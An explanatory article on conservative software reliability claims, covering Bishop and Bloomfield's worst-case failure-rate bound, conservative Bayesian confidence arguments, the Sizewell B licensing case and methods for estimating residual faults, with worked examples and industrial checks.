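# Peter Bishop and Adelard's Work on Conservative Software Reliability Claims

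## What it means to claim that software is reliable

Software reliability assessment estimates how often a program will fail in use. These estimates matter most for systems that shut down nuclear reactors, control aircraft or set railway signals, where a failure can kill people. A regulator normally has to accept or reject such a system before it has seen much real use, so assessors have to rely on tests, code inspection and judgement, which always leave some doubt. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield work on how to include that doubt in the final estimate without understating the risk. In 1996 they derived a worst-case limit on a program's failure rate using only the number of faults it starts with and its time in use. Researchers have since applied related reasoning to autonomous vehicles.

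According to their City St George's university profiles, *Peter Bishop* and *Robin Bloomfield*, the two share a professorship at the Centre for Software Reliability in London, and both worked earlier for the Central Electricity Generating Board, a British utility. Bloomfield helped found Adelard, a consultancy on the safety and dependability of computer systems, in 1987, and Bishop is its chief scientist. The cyber security company NCC Group bought Adelard in April 2022, according to its *Acquisition of Adelard LLP*, and still owns it.

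### Why a program has a probability of failing

Some software experts once rejected the idea that a program could have a probability of failure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), recall having this argument some thirty years earlier. A program that gives a wrong answer on some input will give it again whenever exactly the same circumstances recur. The experts called such failures "systematic" and concluded that it was meaningless to talk about their probability.

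Probability is the right tool for describing when software will fail, even though software is deterministic. A *fault* is a defect in a program that causes a failure whenever certain inputs or conditions occur, and a *failure* is an event in which the system does not do what is required of it. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, places the determinism in the way a fault turns into a failure. Suppose a reactor shutdown program mishandles one rare combination of pressure and temperature readings. Nobody knows beforehand which combination it is or when the plant will next produce it, so the time of the next failure is uncertain.

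How often software fails depends on its *operational profile*, the probabilities with which different inputs and situations arise in use. Strictly speaking, a program has a reliability only for a given profile. Two sites can run the same operating system, with the same faults, and see very different failure rates because they use it in different ways.

Engineers measure reliability in two main ways. The *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) is the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen demand, which suits protection systems because they act only when something goes wrong. The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per unit of operating time, and it suits systems that run continuously, such as flight control.

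Neither number is ever known exactly, so an assessor also has to state how sure they are of a claim about it. The pfd describes how the system behaves, while *confidence* is the probability the assessor gives that a claim about the pfd is true. "The pfd is below 1 in 1,000, with 99% confidence" therefore contains two probabilities, and much of what follows concerns what happens when people leave out the confidence.

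### What 4,602 successful demands are worth

The most direct way to gain confidence in a system is to test it on many demands and see whether it fails. If its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is p, and the outcome of one demand does not affect the next, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 would get through 4,602 demands without failing only about 1% of the time.

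Turning that into an assessor's confidence takes a starting belief. The simplest is to treat every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that the pfd is still worse than some value y after n successes:

(1 − y)ⁿ⁺¹

If y = 0.001 and n = 4,602, the result is 0.999⁴⁶⁰³, which is just under 0.01, so the assessor can be 99% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues also use 4,602 as their example.

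They attach two conditions to it. Testers must pick each demand with the same probability as it has in real use, and they must notice every failure and report none that did not happen. If one type of demand makes up 1 in 500 of all real calls, the program fails on every one of them, and the test set leaves them out, the program could pass a million tests and still have a pfd of 1 in 500. An assessor is seldom sure that both conditions hold, and so should have less than 99% confidence. How much less is hard to calculate and is usually left to expert judgement.

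If the program fails during the test, the repair may introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. For safety-critical software, Littlewood thinks the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and restart the count from zero.

### One failure in a billion hours

The amount of testing needed grows in proportion to the reliability claimed. To claim a pfd of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence, the tester needs about 46,000 failure-free demands, which is laborious but possible. For systems that run continuously, the same confidence requires failure-free running for about 4.6 times the claimed mean time to failure. Claiming a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours therefore takes about 46,000 hours of testing, a little over five years on a single copy.

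Civil aviation usually requires flight-critical systems to have a failure probability of one in a billion per hour, and some railway signalling applications have reportedly required one in a trillion. To demonstrate one in a billion, the test would have to run for 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years, without a failure. Even with a thousand copies running continuously, the test would take more than 500 years.

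Littlewood gives another version of the same limit that is easier to remember. After a system has run for some period, such as a year, without failing, an assessor with no other evidence can claim only an even chance that it will run for another period of the same length without failing.

An assessor could also use the whole history of debugging, instead of just the failure-free run at the end. Reliability tends to grow as programmers find and remove faults, and statistical models can extrapolate the trend. But further debugging brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood describes, the estimated mean time to failure reached 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of execution and 1,054 seconds after 74,364, so a gain of less than fourfold took nearly twelve times as much execution. Faults that appear often tend to appear first, and removing them leaves the rare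 ones. Littlewood cites a 1984 study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years.

Other kinds of evidence help less than one might hope. Good development practice is surely necessary, but an assessor can infer from it at most what to expect on average, and individual projects vary. Separate teams can write backup versions of a program, but experiments have shown that these versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so an assessor cannot simply multiply their failure probabilities together. A mathematical proof that the code meets its specification does not help if the specification is wrong.

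Software can be that reliable even if no one can demonstrate it in advance. Littlewood points out that the service records of some airliners have borne out the claims their makers made before the aircraft flew.

### Sizewell B

The reliability requirements for a nuclear power station are modest compared with those of aviation. When British regulators considered the licence for the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s, the station's safety case required the primary protection system to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 1 in 10,000. That system ran on about 100,000 lines of software, and a much simpler hard-wired system backed it up.

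The extensive evidence for the software included the record of how the developers had produced it, intensive testing, and the largest static analysis (examining code without running it) that anyone had attempted with the tools of the time. But the analysis did not work on some of the more complex code, and the tests did not follow the operational profile, so nobody could apply the 4,602-demand style of calculation to them. The industry's experts could not agree that the evidence justified a claim of 1 in 10,000.

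A review of the wider plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the original case had claimed less reliability for the backup system than could be justified. The regulators accepted the software at the weaker figure. Engineers ran extensive tests that did represent real demands only after the regulators had licensed the reactor, and those tests supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence.

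The number held up, but the reasoning behind it is harder to defend. Bishop and colleagues, including Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo and David Wright, reconstruct part of it roughly as follows: the experts were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, they would claim only 1 in 1,000 to be safe, and that claim was so cautious that the plant's safety calculations could treat it as the true value. Bishop had been heavily involved in assessing the Sizewell software, according to his university profile.

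Stepping back to a weaker claim sounds prudent, but it does not by itself account for the doubt that remains. Its convenience is that a single number is much easier to use in the calculations for a whole plant than a spread of beliefs. Nobody had said how confident "reasonably confident" was. If it meant 99%, there remained a 1% chance that the probability of failure on demand was worse than 1 in 10,000, possibly much worse. Published standards offered little help. The international standard IEC 61508, which ties grades of safety software to failure probabilities, had no guidance on how confident anyone should be that a system belonged in its grade.

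### A bound from a single belief

The 2011 paper is about when this kind of step back is legitimate. It requires only one statement from the assessor, that the pfd is no worse than y with confidence 1 − x, where x is the doubt. Experts find it hard to give even this one pair of numbers, and they usually can't give a full probability distribution for the pfd.

The plant's calculation uses the chance that the system fails on the next randomly chosen demand. This is the average of the possible values of the pfd, each weighted by how strongly the assessor believes in it. The assessor has not said how that belief is spread across the values, so Bishop and colleagues assume the spread that makes the chance of failure highest.

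Start with the good interval, from 0 to y. It holds belief of 1 − x in total, and the average comes out highest if all of it sits at the top end, on y exactly. The bad interval runs from y to 1 and holds the doubt, x. Its worst end is 1, a system that fails every time. The average is then

y(1 − x) + 1 · x = x + y − xy

and no other spread of belief that fits the assessor's statement can give a higher one.

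An assessor might make the strong-sounding claim of 99% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 100,000. Then y = 0.00001 and x = 0.01, so the bound is 0.01 + 0.00001 − 0.0000001, or 0.0100099. That is about 1 in 100, a thousand times worse than the claim, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. The bound would still be 1 in 100 if the assessor were 99% confident that the system could never fail.

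The formula also runs backwards. To use a figure of 0.001 in the plant's calculation, the assessor needs a doubt of no more than

x = (0.001 − y) / (1 − y)

With y = 0.00001, the permitted doubt is 0.00099, so the required confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 100,000 is 99.901%. With y = 0.0001, as at Sizewell, the required confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000 is 99.91%, an example that Bishop and colleagues work through. Making the claim ten times stronger raises the permitted doubt only from 0.090% to 0.099%, and no claim can raise it above 0.1%. The Sizewell argument is therefore valid in form, but if it rests on stated belief alone, it requires near-certainty about the figure that the experts could not agree on.

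The bound is for one demand and does not carry over well to many. With the same 99% confidence that the chance of failure per demand is at most 1 in 100,000, multiplying the bound out over 1,000 demands (0.98999 to the power 1,000) gives about a 4 in 100,000 chance that the system survives them all. The true worst-case chance is 98%, because the pessimistic assumption is that the system either hardly ever fails, with 99% probability, or fails every time. Bishop and colleagues warn against this shortcut because the worst case has to be worked out separately for each question.

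A reader may reasonably object that a system which fails on every demand would never have been released. One successful demand is enough to rule out such a system. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident of a pfd below 0.0005. Before any demands are observed, the bound is 0.010495, because the worst case puts the remaining 1% of doubt at a pfd of 1. After only 50 failure-free demands, the bound drops to 0.000573, close to the original claim. A really bad system would probably have failed during those 50 demands, so the worst case now puts the doubt at a pfd of about 0.02, and even a pfd that high has become much less probable.

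But the bound never falls below y, however long the run of successes, because the worst case puts all of the favourable belief at exactly y. Bishop and colleagues concede that this is more pessimistic than a real expert would be after years of failure-free service. One remedy they offer is to let the assessor assign some probability to the system having no faults. They suspect that, at least for a simple and carefully verified design, experts would be more comfortable defending that probability than a claim that a system known to be faulty has a tiny pfd.

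## A worst-case failure rate from the number of faults and the time in use

The 2011 bound starts from an assessor's belief about the probability of failure on demand, whereas *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) starts from the number of faults in the program.

They were looking for an alternative to reliability growth models, which extrapolate statistically from a program's debugging history. No single model is accurate for every program, but engineers can try several on the failures seen so far and gradually learn which to trust, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). According to Adelard's summary of the 1996 paper, extrapolation works reasonably well over the short term but loses its predictive power over periods of use orders of magnitude longer than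 the record. By then the remaining faults are ones that rarely cause failures, so the record contains little evidence of them.

Bishop and Bloomfield make no use of the failure record, so an engineer can calculate their limit before anyone has used the program.

### Deriving the limit

The derivation needs some assumptions, most of them common in reliability modelling. The operational profile stays the same, so each fault causes failures at a constant hourly rate while it remains in the program. Removing one fault does not change the rates of the others. Different faults cause different failures, so the program's failure rate is the sum of the rates of its remaining faults. Finally, programmers find and perfectly repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure.

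Take one fault with rate r. The chance that it causes no failure during T hours of use is exp(−rT), which means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −rT. If it does cause a failure, the programmers remove it and it adds nothing to the failure rate afterwards. If it does not, it is still there and adds r. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after time T is therefore

r · exp(−rT)

Nobody knows r, but very high and very low values both turn out to be fairly harmless. For T = 1,000 hours:

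| The fault causes a failure once every | Chance that it is still there after 1,000 hours | Expected failures per million hours from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.005% | 0.45 |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | 368 |
| 10,000 hours | 90% | 90 |
| 100,000 hours | 99% | 9.9 |

A fault that shows itself every 100 hours has almost certainly gone, and one that shows itself every 100,000 hours is probably still there but hardly matters. To find the worst rate exactly, differentiate the contribution with respect to r, which gives (1 − rT) · exp(−rT). This is positive when r is below 1/T and negative when r is above it, so the contribution peaks at r = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). Whatever its actual rate, a single fault can contribute no more than that. For N faults, the worst-case bound on the expected failure rate is

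N/(eT)

With 10 faults and 1,000 hours of use, the bound is 10/(2.718 × 1,000), or 0.0037 failures per hour, which is about one failure every 272 hours. After 10,000 hours, the bound falls to about one failure every 2,718 hours. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, shows that the same formula holds for systems that act on demand. T is then the number of demands, and the bound is on the probability of failure on the next demand.

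Even with a single fault, the bound falls to aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours only after 368 million hours of use and repair, or about 42,000 years.

The bound is pessimistic because it gives every fault the worst possible rate at a given time, and that rate changes over time. Ten faults that each cause a failure once every 1,000 hours reach the bound at 1,000 hours, but by 10,000 hours they have almost certainly all gone. Real faults probably have widely different rates. If ten faults had rates of one failure per hour, one per 10 hours, one per 100 hours and so on down to one per billion hours, their expected failure rate after 1,000 hours would be about an eighth of the bound. Bishop and Bloomfield's later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derives a less pessimistic limit by assuming a spread of this kind.

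### A limit on an average

The bound applies to the expected failure rate, and a particular program's actual rate can be higher. Suppose a program starts with one fault whose rate is 1/T. After time T, there is a 63% chance that the fault is gone and the failure rate is zero, and a 37% chance that it remains and the failure rate is 1/T, which is 2.7 times the bound. A fault with a rate of 4/T has only a 2% chance of remaining, but if it does, the failure rate is nearly eleven times the bound.

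The actual failure rate varies less, relative to the bound, when there are more faults. If all ten faults in the earlier example have the worst rate, 3.7 of them remain after 1,000 hours on average. Four remaining faults would put the failure rate slightly above the bound, and the chance that four or more remain is about 53%. Seven would put it at nearly twice the bound, and the chance that seven or more remain is about 3%. An assessor who wants to be confident about a particular program therefore has to allow a margin above N/(eT). Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, put the standard deviation in this worst case at √N/(eT), but a direct calculation gives a value about 1.3 times as large.

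### Imperfect repairs and changes in use

Programmers do not always find a fault the first time it causes a failure. Suppose each failure has a 1 in d chance of leading to a repair, so that a fault causes d failures on average before someone removes it. The chance that it is still there after time T is then exp(−rT/d), and its contribution, r · exp(−rT/d), peaks at r = d/T with a value of d/(eT). For N faults the bound becomes

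Nd/(eT)

If programmers repair each fault after two failures on average, the limit for ten faults after 1,000 hours doubles to 0.0074 failures per hour. Bishop and Bloomfield describe d as the number of failures before the repair, which is not quite the same as the average. If programmers always fixed a fault at exactly its second failure, the limit would be about 0.0084.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, and people can start using the program differently. The 1996 paper examined both problems. Bishop reports that they can make the failure rate jump and then fall again in a saw-tooth pattern, but that the bound should still hold over periods longer than these fluctuations. This gives little reassurance where one failure can kill people, because the failure rate may exceed the bound for a short time.

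A major change in operational profile, such as the move from development testing to real use, is a more serious problem, because testing does not remove faults in features that the testers never use. The original bound becomes valid again only after enough use and repair under the new profile.

### The chance of surviving a further period

Operators often want to know how likely a system is to get through the next year without failing. The 2002 paper extends the theory to answer this question.

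Take a single fault again. After T hours of use and repair, there is a probability of 1 − exp(−rT) that it has shown itself and gone, in which case the program never fails again. Otherwise the fault is still there, and it stays quiet for a further t hours with probability exp(−rt). The chance that the program survives those t hours is therefore

1 − exp(−rT) + exp(−rT) · exp(−rt)

As before, the worst rate lies somewhere in the middle. It is ln(1 + t/T)/t, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the further period is as long as the past one, the worst rate is 0.69/T, both exponentials equal one half, and the chance of survival is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25, or 0.75. For any other period, substituting the worst rate gives a minimum of

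1 − (t/(T + t)) · (1 + t/T)^(−T/t)

A program with N faults survives only if none of them causes a failure, so its minimum chance of survival is the minimum for one fault raised to the power N. For a program that started with ten faults and has had 1,000 hours of use and repair, that minimum is 70% for the next 100 hours but only about 6% for the next 1,000.

Treating N/(eT) as a constant failure rate gives nearly the same answer as this calculation for short periods. The chance of surviving the next 100 hours comes out at 69% instead of 70%. Over long periods the constant rate is far too pessimistic, because it assumes that every program has a small, permanent failure rate, when the fault has often already been removed. For one fault and a further period ten times as long as the past one, it gives a 2.5% chance of survival, while the full formula gives at least 28.5%.

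An assessor who is unsure of N can safely use its average. Suppose the program is equally likely to have no faults or twenty, so that the average is ten. Its chance of surviving another period of length T is then at least 50%, the chance that it has no faults. The formula with N = 10 gives a lower bound of only 6%. Bishop and Bloomfield prove that using the average never overstates the chance of survival.

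### A fraction of a fault

The average number of faults can be less than one, especially if the assessor counts only dangerous faults. In some safety-related systems that run continuously, only 3 to 10% of faults were dangerous, so a program with an estimated ten faults would have 0.3 to 1 dangerous faults. Bishop and Bloomfield treat an average below one as the probability that the program has a fault. An average of 0.1 means that one in ten programs developed in the same way would have a fault.

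A program with one fault has at most a 25% chance of failing during a further period equal to the past one. If there is only a 10% chance that the fault exists, the maximum falls to 2.5%, so the program has at least a 97.5% chance of surviving. However long the further period, the chance of survival never drops below 90%, because there is a 90% chance that the program has no fault.

Most of this result comes from the starting belief. Before any testing, the same assessor could already claim a 90% chance that the program would never fail. An assessor who thinks a program has an even chance of being fault-free could meet a target of 50% survival without running any tests. Bishop and Bloomfield call this belief a strong assumption and suggest that it may be wise to test as though there were one fault, even when the assessor strongly believes there is none.

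### A program that has run without failing

The fractional-fault calculation averages over programs that failed and were repaired as well as programs that never failed, but an assessor normally knows whether the program has failed. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider a program that has not failed or been changed. As in the 2011 paper, they use the least favourable prior that fits what the assessor can justify, an approach called conservative Bayesian inference. In the 2013 paper, the assessor states only the probability that the program has no faults.

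Suppose that probability is 0.9. If the program does have faults, let x be the chance that it would get through the past period without failing. The chance that it would get through the past period and another of the same length is then x². Bayes' rule gives the chance that a program which has survived so far will survive as long again:

(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

The ratio is close to 1 when x is close to 1, because a faulty program then hardly ever fails. It is also close to 1 when x is close to 0, because a faulty program would already have failed, so this one is almost certainly free of faults. The lowest value of the ratio is 0.974, at x = 0.487. If the past period consisted of 1,000 demands, this worst case is a program that fails about once in 1,400 demands.

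There is no need to specify how the remaining 0.1 of belief is spread over the possible failure probabilities. For any spread, the average of x² is never smaller than the square of the average of x, so concentrating all the belief on one value never makes the prediction more favourable. Strigini and Povyakalo prove this for future periods of any length.

The Bayesian result is almost the same as the 0.975 from the fractional fault. Both calculations use the term 0.1(x − x²) for the chance of failure, but the Bayesian one divides it by 0.9 + 0.1x, the probability of having seen no failures, which is close to 1 when the assessor strongly believes there are no faults. The results differ more when that belief is weaker. If the probability of no faults is 0.5, the fractional-fault method gives 0.875 and the Bayesian one gives 0.828.

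The factor of e also appears in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018), which uses the same kind of prior to estimate the risk of catastrophic failure in an underwater vehicle. If θ is the probability that such a failure is impossible, then after n runs without one, the chance of one on the next run is below ((1 − θ)/θ) · 1/(en). With θ = 0.9 and n = 1,000, that is about 4 in 100,000.

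A prior that looks cautious can give a much more optimistic answer than the worst case. Suppose an assessor assumes that, if the program has faults, every pfd between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A faulty program would then fail on half of all demands on average. Such a program would fail almost immediately, so 1,000 successes nearly rule out faults. The chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands is then about 0.006%, compared with 2.6% in the worst case.

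A single failure invalidates the argument, because it proves that the program has a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, since engineers normally react to such a failure by withdrawing the product and looking for the cause. The fractional-fault method has the same weakness. Bishop and Bloomfield offer no standard way to revise N when testing reveals more faults than expected.

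### Starting without a belief about faults

Littlewood and Strigini had already given a simpler formula for a program that has run for time T without failing. They model an assessor who knows nothing about the failure rate beforehand and treats all rates as equally likely. After the failure-free run, the belief in a rate r is proportional to exp(−rT), and averaging the chance of survival over all rates gives

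T/(T + t)

The even chance of surviving for as long again comes from this method, which the table compares with the others. The table's figures for one fault at 10T and 100T differ from those in the 2002 paper, which were misprinted.

| Further period | One fault | Five faults | 0.1 chance of one fault | Conservative Bayesian, 0.9 chance of no faults | Littlewood and Strigini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
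| 0.1T | 0.965 | 0.837 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.909 |
| T | 0.750 | 0.237 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.500 |
| 10T | 0.285 | 0.002 | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.091 |
| 100T | 0.055 | below 0.000001 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.010 |

A worst-case method can give a better answer than one that does not assume the worst, because it uses more information about the program. An assessor who knows that a program started with one fault, and that programmers repair faults perfectly, can rule out many of the possibilities that Littlewood and Strigini's assessor has to consider. This advantage disappears as the number of faults grows. For an even chance of surviving 1,000 hours, Littlewood and Strigini's formula requires 1,000 hours of prior use without a failure. By the worst-case method, a program needs at most 294 hours of prior use if it started with one fault, 789 with two and 2,356 with five.

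The periods are also not always comparable. With one or more faults, T covers the whole history of use, including any failures and repairs. For Littlewood and Strigini, and for the conservative Bayesian calculation, T covers only failure-free running of the current version of the program.

An assessor can add prior knowledge to Littlewood and Strigini's formula too. In the simplest version, the prior counts as b hours of failure-free running before the test, and the chance of surviving another t hours after T failure-free test hours becomes (b + T)/(b + T + t). For an even chance of surviving a million hours after a test of 1,000, b must be 999,000, so nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior.

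Each method therefore depends on a belief that cannot come from the test. Littlewood and Strigini need a prior distribution over failure rates, even if it only expresses ignorance. Strigini and Povyakalo need the probability that the program has no faults, which would have to come from evidence about how well the development and checking methods worked on similar products. They admit that few organisations have such evidence. Bishop and Bloomfield need N, and they concede that it is hard to be sure an estimate of N is accurate, especially when it is below one.

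## Estimating the number of faults, and how the bound fared on real programs

The worst-case bound is proportional to N, the number of faults, so an assessor who counts only half the faults gets a limit half as high as it should be. *Software Reliability Evaluation*, a chapter of the *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, gives British defence engineers the formula but no method for finding N. Bishop, Bloomfield and their colleagues have tried several methods.

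### Counting faults that nobody has found

The quickest way to estimate the number of faults is to multiply the program's length by a typical fault density. Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, puts good commercial practice at about 3 faults per thousand lines, or 3,000 in a program of a million lines. If the developers have kept records, an assessor can instead plot how quickly they found faults and use the slowdown to extrapolate how many remain.

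A more detailed method follows faults through the development process. Bloomfield and Guerra, in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, treat each review or test as a barrier that catches some percentage of the faults that reach it. Suppose programmers make 10 coding faults per thousand lines. Code review catches 70% of them, module tests catch 60% of the rest, and acceptance tests catch 80% of what is left. The number that escapes is

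10 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.24 per thousand lines

Mistakes in the requirements and the design have their own barriers and percentages, and the assessor adds up all the mistakes that get through.

Bloomfield and Guerra tried this at a company that makes safety-critical systems. They calibrated a model on one project of about 1,500 lines and applied it to another with about 2,500 new lines. The model gave an even chance that between 2 and 7 faults remained in the second program, with a middle value of about 4. Users found 5. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one project, and Bloomfield and Guerra had doubts about its data. Estimates of remaining faults also differed by a factor of up to 2.8 between versions of the model built on general industry figures and versions built on the company's own.

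It is hard to tell from a project's records whether the barriers work as well as the assessor thinks. If the detection rate of each check in the example were ten percentage points lower, 0.6 faults per thousand lines would escape, two and a half times as many as before. Yet the number found during development would fall only from 9.76 to 9.40. In Bloomfield and Guerra's model, too, the quality of the reviews hardly affected the total found but greatly affected the number left behind.

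Test coverage offers another route. If the tests have never run a tenth of the code, then perhaps a tenth of the faults have had no chance to show themselves. Bishop's general formula is

N = N₀ · U^F

where N₀ is the number of faults before testing, U is the fraction of the program that the tests have not covered, and F measures how closely fault detection follows coverage. With F = 1, leaving 10% of the program uncovered leaves 10% of the faults. With F = 2 it leaves only 1%. F can exceed 1 when a fault affects several parts of the program, because running any of them may reveal it. Bishop (2002), in *Estimating Residual Faults from Code Coverage*, uses the theory to justify the simple proportional estimate, and warns that an assessor needs to know how much of the code is unreachable. Code that can never run would otherwise look like code that nobody has tested.

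### A safety-related system of 200,000 lines

Bishop and Bloomfield reported in 1996 that the bound appeared to agree with a wide range of industrial and experimental data. Bloomfield and Guerra later added that the bound can be extremely pessimistic but is in many cases within a factor of 3 to 10 of the real figure.

Bishop gives enough detail to check the bound for one safety-related system. Its developers had written 200,000 lines of new code and found about 800 faults in it, 25 of them dangerous. Bishop estimated from the trend in fault discovery that 20 to 40 faults remained when operational testing began. The final tests lasted 1,060 hours. The reciprocal of the bound is the minimum mean time between failures, eT/N, which is 144 hours for 20 faults and 72 hours for 40.

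The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours, during which seven more faults appeared. The average time between failures was about 430 hours, three to six times the predicted minimum.

The margin is partly due to the comparison, because the prediction applies to the moment testing ended, while the 430 hours is an average over a later period. If the programmers kept making repairs, the software was still improving during that period. The survival formula from the 2002 paper allows for those repairs. It gives each fault at most a 46% chance of first appearing in the 3,000 hours after the initial 1,060, so 20 to 40 faults should produce no more than 9 to 18 failures on average. The seven observed failures are still below this limit, but much closer to it.

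The evidence on dangerous faults is thinner. About 3% of the faults found in development were dangerous, so Bishop assumed that one or two of those remaining were too. The bound then predicts at least 2,880 hours between dangerous failures with one such fault, or 1,440 with two. No dangerous failures occurred in the 3,000 hours. That result would not have been surprising even in the worst case the bound allows, where the chance of seeing none was 54% with one dangerous fault and 29% with two.

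### Safety integrity levels

The developers had followed a process meant for the lowest of the four safety integrity levels (SILs) in the standard IEC 61508. At that level, a continuously running system should have at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The prediction was about 35 to 70 times worse, which was acceptable only because other safeguards around the equipment would limit the harm from a dangerous failure.

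Bishop's complaint is that the standard recommends development techniques for each level without any technical basis for linking them to the failure rates. Developers can then follow the recommended techniques and claim the failure rate that goes with them. The bound supplies a link, since it can be rearranged to give the largest number of dangerous faults that a target failure rate λ permits:

N = e · λ · T

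With 10,000 hours of testing, the lowest level permits 0.27 dangerous faults, which means at least a 73% chance that the program has none. Each higher level permits a tenth as many as the one below. The highest permits 0.0003, which means at least a 99.97% chance of none.

Bishop would define the software levels by these numbers and ask developers for evidence that their methods achieve them. Program size would then matter, which it does not when a list of techniques defines the levels. The same process applied to 10,000 lines instead of 200,000 might leave about 0.05 dangerous faults, which Bishop considers few enough for the lowest level. That is true after 10,000 hours of testing, but after the 1,060 hours that the larger system received, the limit would be 0.03, and the smaller program would exceed it too.

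Bishop also proposed adding weaker levels, starting at one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours, because many legitimate safety-related systems fall below the existing scale. Since most faults in the example were harmless, he suggested that designers might gain as much by limiting the consequences of faults as by removing them.

### A logic controller with six known faults

In *Estimating PLC logic program reliability*, Bishop tested the coverage method on an industrial controller that used motors and position sensors to move a mechanical device. Its program was a network of logic gates with 36 inputs and 10 outputs. The customer's acceptance tests had found six faults, and Bishop built a simulator in which each fault could be switched on or off.

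Lines of code mean little in such a network, so Bishop counted the cases in which changing one input changes one output. There were 236. About 220,000 customer tests had covered 195 of them, leaving U = 0.174. The value of F that best fitted the data was 1.8, and with six faults to begin with, the estimate was

6 × 0.174^1.8 = 0.26

Bishop interpreted this fractional fault as a probability and concluded that there was at least a 74% chance that no faults remained. The customer later ran more than a million tests and found no faults.

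Starting from six faults and 220,000 tests, the worst-case method gives a 41% chance of surviving another 100,000 demands, and Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives at most 69%. The fractional fault estimate gives a 74% chance of surviving any number of demands under any operational profile.

But the claim depends heavily on F, which Bishop fitted to the same six faults. If F were 1, the estimate would be 1.04 faults instead of 0.26, and the 74% would no longer be guaranteed. Bishop thinks it is probably safer to assume F = 1 and choose tests that cover as much as possible. The million clean tests cannot show whether the right probability was 74% or 40%, because they were run on only one program.

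The choice of tests greatly affected how quickly the faults appeared. Setting each input on or off at random, with equal chances, revealed none of the six faults in 1,000 tests and took between 10,000 and 100,000 tests to reveal them all. Bishop also designed a balanced set of random tests, adjusting the chances for each input so that the outputs changed more often. These found four faults in the first 10 tests and all six within 486. One balanced test gave about as much coverage as 1,000 of the plain random ones, as Bishop (2003) reports in *MC/DC based estimation and detection of residual faults in PLC logic networks*.

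### Moving the bound to a new operational profile

The difference between the tests also shows why a change in operational profile is dangerous. Five of the controller's six faults caused a failure on 30 to 40% of the balanced tests, but on only about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000 of the plain random ones. A controller tested with plain random inputs could look reliable, then fail almost at once if its inputs in use resembled the balanced tests.

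Bishop had worked out a correction for this in 2002. It assumes that a fault's failure rate is proportional to how often the program runs the block of code containing it. If users run a block ten times as often as the testers did, the bound for a fault in that block rises tenfold. Nobody knows which block contains the fault, so the assessor averages the ratio of use to testing over the whole program, giving longer blocks more weight.

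A program might have an opening block and two branches, each ten lines long. The testers send 99% of runs down the first branch and 1% down the second, but in use the split is even. The opening block then runs as often as it did in testing, the first branch about half as often, and the second 50 times as often. The average of 1, 0.505 and 50 is 17.2, so the bound rises about seventeenfold. If the testers had split their runs evenly, no later change in the split would have raised the bound. Bishop calls this fair testing and thinks it unlikely that anyone could achieve it perfectly in a real program, because of loops, shared subroutines and linked decisions.

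Bishop checked the correction on a reactor shutdown program with 12 known faults and on PREPRO, a European Space Agency program for analysing antennas, with 28. He measured how often each fault caused a failure under different profiles, then used those rates to calculate the effect of testing under one profile and operating under another, without actually debugging the programs. The corrected bounds held for both programs. If the profile stays the same, the derivation guarantees that the failure rate calculated this way can't exceed N/(eT), so only a change of profile could test the theory.

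The controller was a harder case. From how often each pattern of outputs occurred under the two kinds of test, Bishop calculated that moving from plain random to balanced inputs would raise the bound by a factor of 1,893 on average. A more pessimistic factor, the average of the six largest ratios, was 3,775. The published failure probabilities show what happens if the switch comes after 10,000 plain random tests:

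| | Expected probability of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| Before the switch | 0.00016 |
| Original bound | 0.00022 |
| After the switch | 0.74 |
| Bound using the average factor | 0.42 |
| Bound using the pessimistic factor | 0.83 |

The failure probability rises by more than three orders of magnitude and exceeds the bound based on the average. Bishop suspects that the faults lay disproportionately in the parts of the logic whose use increased most. The pessimistic bound held in his results, but barely. After 30,000 tests, the rounded probabilities in the paper put the controller's failure probability about 6% above that bound, though rounding could explain the gap. A limit of 0.83 would also not help anyone decide whether to install the controller.

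Switching in the opposite direction, from balanced tests to plain random inputs, should raise the bound by a factor of at most 1.3, but the actual failure probability fell about a hundredfold. Bishop advises continuing to test under a realistic profile while adding tests of the code that profile seldom reaches.

### Assuming a spread of failure rates

In 2003 Bishop and Bloomfield replaced the single worst-case failure rate with a realistic spread of rates. To reach a deeply nested piece of code, a program has to take a particular branch at each of many decisions, so the probability of reaching it is the product of the probabilities of taking each branch. Products of many varying factors tend towards a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. If faults are equally likely to be anywhere in the code, their failure rates should follow roughly the same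 distribution.

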